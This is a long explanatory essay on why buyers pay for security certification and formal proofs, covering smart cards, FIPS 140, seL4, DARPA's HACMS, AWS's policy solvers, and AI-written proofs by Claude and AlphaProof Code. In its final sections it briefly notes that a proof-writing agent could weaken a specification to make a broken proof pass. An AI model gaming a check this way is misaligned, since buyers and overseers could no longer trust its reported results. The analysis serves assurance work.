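Smart cards developed quite differently. A smart card is a card or document, such as a bank card, national identity card or electronic passport, with a small computer that stores secret keys. The table shows an undated count of certificates from the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List*.

| Product type | Current certificates | Archived certificates |
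|---|---|---|
| Smart cards, chips and related devices | 712 | 1,337 |
| Multi-function devices, such as office printers | 252 | 449 |
| Network devices | 238 | 645 |
| Operating systems | 39 | 200 |
| Firewalls and similar devices | 39 | 217 |
| Databases | 13 | 84 |
| All other types | 493 | 1,485 |
| Total | 1,786 | 4,417 |

*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports 1,619 current certificates at the end of 2021, and the total has grown slowly since. Smart cards account for 40% of current certificates and operating systems for about 2%. Part of the difference comes from how long certificates last. The sec-certs certificate database, *Common Criteria*, lists a French passport application and an American network product certified on the same day in June 2026. The passport application's certificate lasts five years and the network product's lasts two.

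The difference in assurance levels is larger. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,394 certified products using data from November 2023 and found that 97% of smart cards had reached EAL4 or higher. About half of all active certificates were at those levels, and 72% of these were for smart cards.

Public authorities that issue identity documents created much of this demand, and some of them write the requirements themselves. Japan's Digital Agency developed the protection profile for an application on the country's identity cards (IPA, *Certification Report*, 2026), and another public body wrote the profile for the cards (IPA, 2025). European governments buy certified passport chips, and EU law requires certification for devices that create the most legally secure kind of electronic signature. Visa, Mastercard and other payment networks approve chips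 through EMVCo, a company they own jointly. EMVCo runs its own security evaluations, so the table understates the amount of evaluation that card buyers demand.

These buyers have good reasons to insist on certification before issuing a card. A thief can take a stolen card to a laboratory and measure its power use or probe the chip. The legitimate holder may also attack the card, for example to add false credit to a travel card. Once millions of people carry the cards, the issuer cannot easily repair them, and a passport may stay in use for ten years. The issuer also bears much of the loss if the chip fails, and because it chooses the supplier, it can refuse any chip without a certificate.

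The economics also favour certifying cards. If an EAL4 evaluation costs $750,000 and a government orders 10 million cards, the evaluation adds 7.5 cents to the cost of each card. An operating system can match those volumes, but a card has far less software to examine and needs far fewer releases, so its maker pays a smaller *F* and pays the upkeep cost *c* less often. Because the issuer refuses to buy uncertified cards, *m* is the whole margin on the sale.

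Suppliers reduce the cost further by reusing certified parts. A chip maker first certifies the chip, another company certifies an operating system that runs on it, and a third can add a passport application without paying to have the chip and operating system evaluated again. Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of smart card products reused another certified product in some way, compared with 3% of other products. Germany and the Netherlands limit the risk of relying on old evaluations by requiring a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months.

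Reuse also spreads mistakes. An Infineon chip that 77 certified products depended on, more than any other component, had a flaw called ROCA. The chip's software library generated encryption keys in a way that made some of them practical to crack. Laboratories had certified chips with this flaw as resistant to highly capable attackers. To rule out the flaw, the chip's maker would have needed to prove something about how hard the keys were to guess. A proof that the code followed the library's design would not have helped, because the design itself produced the weak keys.

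Most of these buyers paid for expert attacks rather than proof. The Japanese profile, for example, requires the highest grade of vulnerability testing but only EAL4, which involves no formal methods. Some chip makers certify their chips at EAL6 and supply a formal model of the security rules, so the market supports a limited amount of proof. The smart card is still the best example of lasting demand for expensive assurance, and it suggests that buyers who can choose their evidence will often choose skilled testing over proof.

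### Separation kernels and other small products

A few products outside the smart card market have reached the levels that require formal methods. Several are separation kernels, small operating systems that divide one computer into compartments and let data pass between them only through approved channels. A military aircraft can use one to handle both secret and unclassified data on the same processor, a modern version of the problem the Air Force had in 1970.

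Green Hills Software, an American company, had its INTEGRITY-178B kernel certified at EAL6 with some additional requirements. The "178B" refers to DO-178B, the aviation software standard. The company had already prepared evidence for aircraft makers, which probably reduced the cost of the security evaluation. Its customers on defence programmes such as the F-35 fighter cared about both safety and secrecy.

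This demand weakened in the United States in 2011, when the NSA withdrew the protection profile for separation kernels, arguing that a kernel's conformance alone was not enough evidence that the larger system would protect its secrets. Certification continued elsewhere. France's security agency certified ProvenCore, a kernel from the French company ProvenRun, at EAL7 in 2019, and Huawei's HongMeng kernel has reached EAL6.

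Several makers of data diodes, which let data flow between two networks in only one direction, have reported certification at EAL7. There is little to prove about a data diode beyond the absence of a return path.

### FIPS 140: a requirement without waivers

FIPS 140, the other route that NSTISSP 11 accepted, covers cryptographic modules, the chips and software libraries that encrypt data and manage keys. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under this standard. A 2002 law ended agencies' power to waive the standard, so a vendor without a validated module is much less likely to get an exception than vendors were under the Orange Book.

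Laboratories test the cryptographic modules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results with a Canadian partner. The evidence is mostly tests and documents rather than proofs. Testing suits cryptography better than most software because an encryption algorithm has an exact specification, so a laboratory can compare the module's outputs with known correct answers. Many products can also use the same validated library, which spreads the cost.

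NIAP uses the same infrastructure. Under its rules, a vendor must have a NIST certificate for every algorithm it claims the product uses, if NIST tests that algorithm. Patel describes vendors failing this check because their certificate covers a different key size or processor, or an older version of the library. Laboratories cannot overlook the gap or fill it with their own tests, so the evaluation stops until the vendor obtains the right certificate.

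The firm rule causes delays. By the early 2020s, vendors commonly waited more than a year for the government's review after a laboratory had finished its tests. A vendor that finds a flaw in a validated library faces the patching problem again, since the corrected version may need further review. NIST also set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving validations under FIPS 140-2, the standard's previous version, to a historical list that agencies can use for existing systems but not for new ones. Vendors who wanted further federal sales therefore had to get validated under FIPS 140-3.

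FIPS 140 has spread to some private buyers. Browser makers and the companies that issue security certificates for websites agree on rules through the CA/Browser Forum. The rules require issuers to keep their signing keys in hardware that meets FIPS 140 or has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 or above. An issuer that ignores them risks having browsers reject its certificates, which would destroy its business. Issuers therefore have almost no practical alternative to buying validated hardware, even though they have no legal duty to do so.

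### The American and European schemes in 2026

The Common Criteria now serves two different markets. In the United States, NIAP's certificates still determine which commercial products agencies can buy for national security systems, but they are based on standard tests for each product category. European schemes continue to certify smart cards at the higher assurance levels. International recognition has shrunk accordingly. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, countries now recognise one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile they developed together.

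The European Union has brought its members' national schemes under a common one, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. By mid-2026 France was issuing EUCC certificates for passport and signature applications at EAL4 and EAL5 with additional requirements. The EUCC has two grades, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume, and a vendor can reach "high" without a formal proof.

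## Defence agencies and cloud companies pay for proofs, 2009 to 2026

Under the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, vendors had to pay for proofs themselves and hope that sales would cover the cost. Since 2009, defence and security agencies have paid directly for some of the most ambitious proofs about software, usually as research. Amazon has done the same for software that its cloud business depends on. These buyers got proofs that earlier vendors had never managed to finish, but few of them then bought proved products in quantity.

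### seL4 and the cost of a proved kernel

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, finished a proof about a small operating system kernel called seL4. Like the separation kernels that Green Hills sold to aircraft makers, seL4 divides a computer into partitions and controls what passes between them. The team proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract model of the kernel allows. Boyer and Moore had demanded this link between design and code in 1985, and A1 had required only an informal argument for it. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops a program from changing data (integrity) or learning it (confidentiality) without permission.

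Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and coding, with about 20 of those spent on the proof. For a kernel of 8,700 lines, that is fewer than two lines per person per working day, no faster than the specialists of the early 1980s. But the result was much stronger, and the total includes new, reusable tools and libraries. The group thought it could repeat the project in less than 10 person-years.

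microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of the seL4 group's leader, Gernot Heiser, puts the cost of designing, writing and proving the kernel at under $400 per line, or about $3.5 million. The group compares this with an industry rule of thumb that certification at EAL6 costs $1,000 per line. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million to certify, for less assurance. An earlier kernel, Pistachio, came with no assurance and had cost a third to a half as much as seL4, so on those figures the proof added roughly $2 million.

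That is a low price for the first proof, *F* in the break-even condition, but it excludes the one-off cost of tools. The comparison with EAL6 is also inexact. Certification covers testing, vulnerability assessment and control over the product's life cycle, as a chart from the seL4 project shows, and a proof about the code replaces only part of that. A buyer who must have a certificate would have to pay for both the proof and the certification. Still, the figures make it plausible that proving a small kernel's code costs no more than the older kind of high-assurance evidence.

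### The helicopter test

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid to find out whether software like this would withstand attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2016 (Albon 2025, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*). The aircraft part was a US$18 million project that lasted four and a half years (Computerworld, *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*). The team included NICTA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins and Galois, an American formal methods company.

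The programme used two aircraft. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, explains that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter that all of them could study. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the company's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, whose software only they could access. This also tested whether people who had not invented the methods could use them.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers believed the original helicopter was immune to attack, but professional hackers quickly got into its computer and from there took over the flight controls. On the quadcopter, the researchers had rewritten about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code and divided the main computer into partitions, because an attacker who broke into any part of the old software could reach all of it. They took the same approach with the helicopter, and the hackers then had six weeks to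 attack it and failed.

DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the helicopter's camera. They could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the system. The team repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board, who noticed no change in how the helicopter flew.

The attackers in this test already controlled the camera software, and the proof covered only its isolation from the rest of the system. The result is relevant to AI because a language model could take the camera software's place. The attack also tested things the proof assumed, such as the hardware. However, DARPA sponsored the work and is reporting its own success, and six weeks of failed attacks by one team do not guarantee that the system is secure.

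The methods remained hard to use. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) acknowledges that some need a high level of expertise, that training slows development and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. A later programme, PROVERS, is meant to fix this by funding tools that guide ordinary engineers towards designs that are easy to prove. The tools also reduce the work of repairing a proof after the software changes, which lowers *c* in the break-even condition.

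### Who still pays for seL4 proofs

Some of seL4's creators founded a company called Proofcraft in April 2021 to continue the work. According to Proofcraft (2026), three public bodies are paying for further proofs.

| Buyer | What it is paying for | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors | Confidentiality proof finished in August |
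| DARPA, through PROVERS | A correctness proof, on 64-bit Arm, for a version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor | First completed for RISC-V, another type of processor, in June; move to Arm to follow |
| Cyberagentur (Germany) | Proofs for a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each processor core | Under way, in partnership with the company Kry10 |

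This work is upkeep in a broad sense, because a new type of processor needs new low-level code and the old proof doesn't carry over unchanged. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft finished the correctness proof in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in 2026. Seventeen years after the first result, specialists are still extending it to the hardware and features that customers want.

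One of those features shows how a proof can restrict a product. Until June 2026, the confidentiality proof held only if developers gave each group of programs a fixed share of processor time for the system's whole life. Proofcraft says this made the protection hard to use. It has since proved a version that can switch between prepared schedules, for example to give programs longer turns while the system starts up.

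The three agencies are paying for results rather than copies. seL4 is open source, so a carmaker can use the British-funded proof without paying anyone. Whether the proof gets made then no longer depends on the number of sales, *n*, because a public body covers *F* and each further *c*. But the supplier depends on what a few agencies want next, and Proofcraft would earn nothing directly even if the kernel were widely used.

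### Moving the tools into military programmes

If HACMS had created demand, the armed services should have started buying. By early 2025 some of DARPA's tools had reached official acquisition programmes, but Albon reports that adoption was limited and that DARPA was nudging managers to use idle tools. Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS and by then ran DARPA's information office, blamed a "learned helplessness" about software flaws. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), written by three advisers and fellows at DARPA, called the Army's successes with these methods "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". All of these people were campaigning for wider use, so they may exaggerate the Pentagon's passivity, but they had no obvious reason to understate how much of DARPA's work the Pentagon had adopted.

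*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon official responsible for advanced software, gives a more favourable count of over 20 successful transitions to acquisition programmes. By comparison, more than 80 programmes have adopted the procedure for buying software that the Pentagon introduced in 2020. A "transition" can mean that a programme uses one tool on one component, so the count is a poor measure of how much proved software the services own.

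DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months in which DARPA and each military service jointly fund trials of these methods on equipment already in use. The projects are supposed to measure how much resilience the methods add and how much time, money and expertise they take, and then to produce a guide for other programmes. A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, gives seed money to toolmakers who team up with defence contractors, and has hackers attack each system before and after the work.

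In June 2025 DARPA announced the first capstone, the MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), the Air Force chose it because it had lower technical and cultural barriers than other programmes. That is sensible for a first attempt, but a good result will be weaker evidence about programmes with higher barriers. Saving time is also a large part of the case for the project. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes to catch problems earlier and generate some of the evidence for approval automatically. If that works, a programme manager who doesn't care about proof would still have a reason to pay for it, much as Airbus did when it dropped unit tests.

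Congress has added some pressure. The report on the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production. When Shull presented the unfinished strategy in May 2026, it blamed slow adoption on a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting the tools into ordinary development, a belief that the costs are prohibitive and a lack of guidance that rewards programmes for using them. Shull proposed five levels of evidence that a contract could demand:

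| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture |
| 2 | Descriptions of every valid input at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety, meaning that the code is free of a class of errors that lets attackers corrupt or steal data |
| 4 | Models of the system, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | A specification of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats |

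The levels don't repeat the Orange Book's mistake of tying assurance to a set of features, and each specifies what must be delivered, which the Autodin II contract failed to do. A programme could also start cheaply at level 1. But in May 2026, after funding this line of research for 14 years, the Pentagon was still working out how to buy the results. The same presentation includes questions for industry about how the government would describe the requirements for a security upgrade, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded.

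### How AWS turns access policies into logic

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has brought formal verification to far more users than any defence programme. Its customers write policies that state who may open which data. The rules can interact in ways that are hard to see, and a mistake can expose a company's files to the public. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas and checks them with solvers, programs that either find values that make a formula true or show that none exist.

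Suppose a policy allows any request that comes from network A or network B, and any request from organisation 2. It also denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. A denial overrides a permission. Write *a* and *b* for the two networks and *o₁* and *o₂* for the organisations. The policy then grants a request exactly when

(a ∨ b ∨ o₂) ∧ ¬(b ∧ ¬o₁)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find out whether anyone outside organisation 1 can get in, the tool adds the condition ¬o₁ and asks a solver for a request that satisfies the whole formula. Here the solver finds one, since organisation 3 could send a request from network A. If no such request existed, the solver's answer would amount to a proof that the policy keeps everyone else out. Real policies contain text patterns that make the problem much harder, so Zelkova runs several solvers at once and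 takes the first answer.

AWS soon learned that most customers would not write a specification to check their policies against. It built Access Analyzer, which computes a short list of who can reach a customer's data, so the customer only has to decide whether each entry is intended and doesn't need to know any logic. For the example, the list would have three entries: network A, organisation 2, and organisation 1 when it uses network B. The second entry is slightly too broad, because the policy blocks organisation 2 on network B, but AWS accepted some imprecision to keep the list readable. This approach works because nearly every customer wants to know who can reach its data. Somebody still has to write down rules that are specific to one business, such as a retailer's rules about refunds.

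Solver queries for access policies grew from about a thousand a day to a billion a day within five years. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives a more recent figure of about a billion calls a day for a single solver, cvc5, across several products, including one that checks AI-written text. These figures show that automatic proof can run at enormous scale, but they are a poor measure of demand because a check runs whenever a customer changes certain storage policies, even if the customer has never heard of formal verification.

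Customers who set up their own checks are better evidence of demand. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes checks that let a customer define a security standard and block any policy that fails it. Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund, was an early user of Zelkova and valued it for showing that the fund's policies did not let data leak out. This endorsement suggests that a financial firm with skilled security staff will use proof when its cloud supplier provides the tools. It doesn't show how much the firm would have paid for them separately.

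Running proofs as a service also requires upkeep. When AWS tried to replace one solver with a newer version, the new one failed to answer within 30 seconds some queries that the old one had solved. If a query goes unanswered, the storage service assumes the data might be public and locks it. The upgrade could have shut customers out of their own files, or even out of a house with a smart lock. AWS kept the old solver and added a corrected version of the new one beside it.

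### Proofs that AWS buys for itself

Access Analyzer helps customers check their own policies, but AWS also pays for proofs about software that customers never see. Rungta (2024) reports that AWS replaced the engine that grants or denies requests, trillions of times a day, with a formally verified one, after running more than a quadrillion tests over several months to make sure that customers would notice no difference. The tests were needed because a proof can establish that the new engine meets its specification, but not that it matches the old engine's actual behaviour, which customers relied on.

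AWS also hired Galois to verify cryptographic code. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill report in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the proofs rerun automatically after every change to the code, and a change that breaks a proof cannot be deployed. Engineers who know nothing about proofs can keep editing the code, and many small changes cost almost nothing, so AWS has in effect paid in advance to lower *c*.

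AWS has reason to buy these proofs even without charging customers for them. An error in the authorisation engine could expose every customer at once, and AWS would bear much of the damage. It can also spread the cost of one proof over its entire business. Like Airbus, AWS keeps whatever its proofs save. Airbus could count the tests it no longer ran, but AWS's savings are mostly avoided losses, so outsiders can't tell whether the proofs have paid for themselves. Its purchases do show that a large technical company will buy proofs from a specialist, at least for a few critical components.

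### What other clients will buy

Galois, an employee-owned contract research company with 110 people (Dodds 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*), has tried to sell to a wider range of clients. Mike Dodds, one of its principal scientists, has been on many of its sales calls. He explains in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that most of them end without a project, usually because the client would get more value from spending the money on something else. This account is unusually credible because it comes from a seller. The people on these calls had already shown some interest, so the success rate among companies in general is presumably lower.

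Clients want some benefit early. In a typical proof, the supplier spends months on definitions and minor results, and the client gets little until the main theorem is finished. seL4 had this problem, but Dodds points out that it and similar showpieces had research funding. When he tells prospective clients that the work would take four times as long and cost eight times as much as they had in mind, most don't call back. Access Analyzer gives customers findings soon after they switch it on. Shull's five levels are meant to provide a similarly early benefit for weapons by letting a programme buy something small first.

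Dodds also says, with some exaggeration, that "no one cares about correctness". Companies, even some whose products fly or drive, have already allowed for the cost of bugs. A colleague at Galois spoke to a manager at a maker of high-assurance systems who saw no benefit in better correctness because it didn't affect the company's sales. The manager did want help with compliance testing. The company's engineers were writing millions of tests by hand, and it could not sell the product without those tests.

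AWS and the agencies that fund Proofcraft are exceptions to Dodds's rule. But the manager's answer fits Honeywell, which expected proof to add few sales, and Airbus, which used proof to replace tests. It also suggests that the Air Force's 12 to 18 months of testing will give contractors a stronger reason to buy formal methods than the helicopter did.

Even clients who care about correctness often have cheaper ways to improve it. Dodds has met prospective clients with no test suite, and could not honestly tell them that a proof was the best use of their money. The code that Galois verified in AWS's cryptographic library, by contrast, had already been through years of audits. If proof makes sense only after every other method, the market is limited to a tiny number of critical components at the most cautious and best-funded organisations. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal methods,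 writes in the newsletter Computer Things that clients have to be afraid of bugs but "not TOO afraid", because the companies most serious about correctness want end-to-end verification, which Wayne doesn't offer.

The last difficulty is agreeing on what the client has bought. For AWS's library, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs meant. Details that look minor to a client can change the price drastically. Galois first proved the main theorems for a fixed set of key sizes, and extending them to any size took nearly as much work again. A bank that wanted a proof about refunds to hold for any limit, not just $500, might pay almost nothing extra or twice as much, and even the supplier may not know which in advance.

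Caveats also tend to disappear as people pass a result along. Dodds describes how a client's engineers simplify them, its chief technology officer drops them, and its publicists announce that the system has no bugs. The same thing happens at DARPA, whose deputy director, Rob McHenry, told an audience of defence companies in 2025 that "today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", as Military Embedded Systems reported. A contractor who took that literally would be an angry customer when someone found a flaw that a proof didn't cover.

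## Proofs written by AI and what they cost a buyer, 2025 to 2026

For half a century, proofs were expensive because they required skilled labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that the seL4 kernel took 23 lines of proof for every line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work. Less than a year later, AI companies used language models to write far longer proofs within weeks. Buyers still have to know what they want proved, and cheap proofs make it harder to tell which ones are valuable.

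### How a language model writes a proof

To prove the limit on the refund gate, an AI agent would start from a fixed statement that every request the gate passes is for at most $500. Its first attempt might split the argument into the gate's two branches but not explain why the second is safe. The proof checker would reject this attempt and show what remains unproved. In response, the agent would add a step that uses the gate's own comparison with $500 and try again. It would continue until the checker accepted the proof or the budget ran out.

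Failed attempts do no harm, and nobody has to read the finished proof. This removes most of the labour, but someone still has to write the statement to be proved and define its terms, such as "request" and "pass".

In 2025, writing proofs with AI still required an expert. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Dodds used Anthropic's Claude Code to translate an old research paper into Lean. The agent completed many complex steps alone. Occasionally it got a concept wrong, recorded the error in its comments and later relied on them. Finding such errors took so long that Dodds thought the project had probably been slower than working by hand. Dodds trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them, but not the definitions, which would have needed a laborious audit.

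A proof checker cannot catch a theorem that is true but has the wrong meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the claim into Lean but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

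Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another benchmark, leading models wrote descriptions of real software that scored nearly 100% on grammar and about 46% on whether they matched the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that customers need experts, but the figures come from other researchers.

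### Turning 239 tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, found a way to avoid writing most specifications from scratch. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on widely used software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary data, such as a damaged image file, to a library to see whether the library crashes.

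Fuzz tests find many bugs but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ different ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need 38 billion years to finish. A proof can cover all possible inputs, and a fuzz test already contains most of what the proof's specification needs, because it identifies which part of the library to run and everyone agrees that the code shouldn't crash.

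EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems for 239 tests, each stating that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check written into the code). Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a system similar to Lean, and Rocq's checker compared them with the stated properties. The project took a few weeks.

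*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines per test, and 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of achievement because models are not required to write concisely, but nobody could have written proofs this long by hand.

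Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched some libraries before proving them correct, so a customer who runs an unpatched version can't rely on the proof. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for tests that Claude could not prove, so the method doesn't always succeed.

A theorem would still hold if a decompression library returned the wrong file without crashing, unless an assertion in the test caught the mistake. The proofs also assume that the program is single-threaded (does one thing at a time), has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a RISC-V processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, with a different version of the standard C library. A bank that uses one of the 123 libraries on ordinary servers is therefore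 running different machine code from the code that Claude's proof covers.

Leip's employer, the security company Zellic, is trying to close this gap for x86 with a partner, V12. The x86 code is much harder to analyse. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version Zellic had to handle. After about six weeks, the companies published a proof of a security property that covers complete runs of one x86 program. The proof assumes the exact processor in their test machine and allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

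### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind chose one important library and tried to prove much more about it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The main properties were:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the first key that two users agree on.
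- **Authentication:** a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** the conversation becomes private again after such a theft, once the two users have exchanged new keys.

In this system, one agent writes the specification under human guidance, and people approve the result. Other agents then write proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it establishes the approved statement. Separating the two tasks matters because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

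The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced "over three million" in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a mathematical description of how 64-bit Arm processors run instructions. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks, to read the trusted lines, and more than 30 years to read the proofs.

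Chaudhuri and colleagues proved properties of the machine code itself, so buyers don't have to trust the compiler the way RATP and Praxis did. Early plans for the Orange Book included this kind of analysis, but it was left out of the final criteria because of a shortage of skilled labour, which AI has now removed.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that DeepMind's proof covers a test program built around libsignal, for sessions and messages between two people, and not the whole library. A company that wanted a secure messaging service would need separate evidence about group chats and the rest of the app.

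Schock (2026), in the German news report *AlphaProof Code*, adds that the work took four weeks and describes a useful check on the specification. DeepMind put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered copy was insecure. The system could not have done so if the specification had been too weak to rule out these bugs. Two known bugs are a small sample, but a buyer could write the same test into a contract and choose bugs that the supplier has not seen.

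Both projects concern conventional software. An AI supplier could use the same methods for the software around a model, such as the refund gate or the sealed environment where an agent runs code, but these methods do not prove how the model itself will behave.

### Fifteen sales instead of 150

The seller in the earlier example needed 150 sales to pay for a first proof and its upkeep over five releases. If AI cuts both costs tenfold, the break-even condition becomes

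n × $100,000 ≥ $1 million + 5 × $100,000

so 15 sales are enough. One large bank could also pay the whole $1.5 million itself, and the number of other customers would no longer matter. The tenfold cut is as hypothetical as the original figures, and the result changes a great deal with the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | First proof | Upkeep per release | Releases | Extra paid per customer | Sales needed |
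|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 million | $1 million | 5 | $100,000 | 150 |
| Both costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $100,000 | 5 | $100,000 | 15 |
| Same, with more releases | $1 million | $100,000 | 20 | $100,000 | 30 |
| People still do a fifth of the original work; AI does the rest for free | $2 million | $200,000 | 5 | $100,000 | 30 |
| Both costs fall tenfold, but competition lowers the price | $1 million | $100,000 | 5 | $10,000 | 150 |

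The fourth case shows that human work limits the savings. If writing and reviewing specifications made up a fifth of the original cost, even free proofs could reduce the total only fivefold. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptographic software company Succinct, suggests that this share can be large. Succinct found that Claude could write the proofs with little supervision, and that writing the trusted base was harder.

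In the fifth case, proof costs a tenth as much, but the seller still needs 150 sales. This could easily happen, because technology that makes proof cheap for one seller also makes it cheap for rivals. If a rival can match a proof in a month, the first seller's price advantage may disappear much sooner than the year or two vendors could expect around 1990. Customers would benefit from the lower price, but a seller who foresaw it would have less reason to be the first to offer a proof.

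Replacing the invented figures with real ones would require at least five measurements from a commercial project:

- the hours that people spent writing and reviewing the specification, and what those people were paid;
- the cost of computing, including the tokens (pieces of text) that the model used on failed attempts;
- the proportion of attempts that ended without a proof;
- the cost of repairing a proof after an ordinary update, as opposed to a trivial one;
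- the extra amount that customers paid for the proved product over an otherwise identical one.

A project's length doesn't determine any of these measurements. Thousands of agents working for four weeks could cost more than a small team working for a year. Failed attempts also add to the cost, so if each attempt costs $100,000 and half fail, each successful proof costs $200,000 on average. The last measurement is probably the hardest to get, because few sellers offer the same product with and without a proof. Honeywell's 5% estimate for SCOMP is still one of the few figures of this kind.

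### What the buyer still has to do

The buyer first has to choose which property to prove. "Doesn't crash" suits almost every library, but most business rules have no such default. The statement about the refund gate is incomplete, because a gate that blocks every request satisfies it. The retailer also needs a statement that the gate passes every refund the policy allows. An AI agent could suggest this, but only the retailer knows which refunds it wants to pay.

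Someone then has to read the specification. Succinct made this easier by placing each theorem in English beside its Lean version, so reviewers could compare the two. AI can help reviewers but can't yet replace them. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models wrote specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and other models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

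The trusted base needs separate examination. kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents built and proved without supervision. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a tester ran Lean-generated code 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application. The tests exposed two bugs outside the scope of the proofs, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Neither bug contradicted the proofs, but a customer would have been exposed to both.

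If the proof covers only a model of the software, as with AWS's Cedar, the buyer also needs evidence that the model matches the code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses a feature of the company's Monad blockchain to show what goes wrong when the model and the code differ. A proof about the compiled program avoids this mismatch.

Finally, the buyer needs a new proof for each release. If the proof covers machine code, the seller has more releases to prove, because a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source code stays the same. In exchange, the trusted base is smaller. According to Lean (2026), older automated methods were too brittle for whole programs because small edits broke the proofs. An agent that can write a proof can also try to repair one, so a contract could reasonably require the seller to rerun the checker before every delivery.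 But the buyer should also ask for a list of changes to the specification, since an agent could make a broken proof pass by weakening what it proves.

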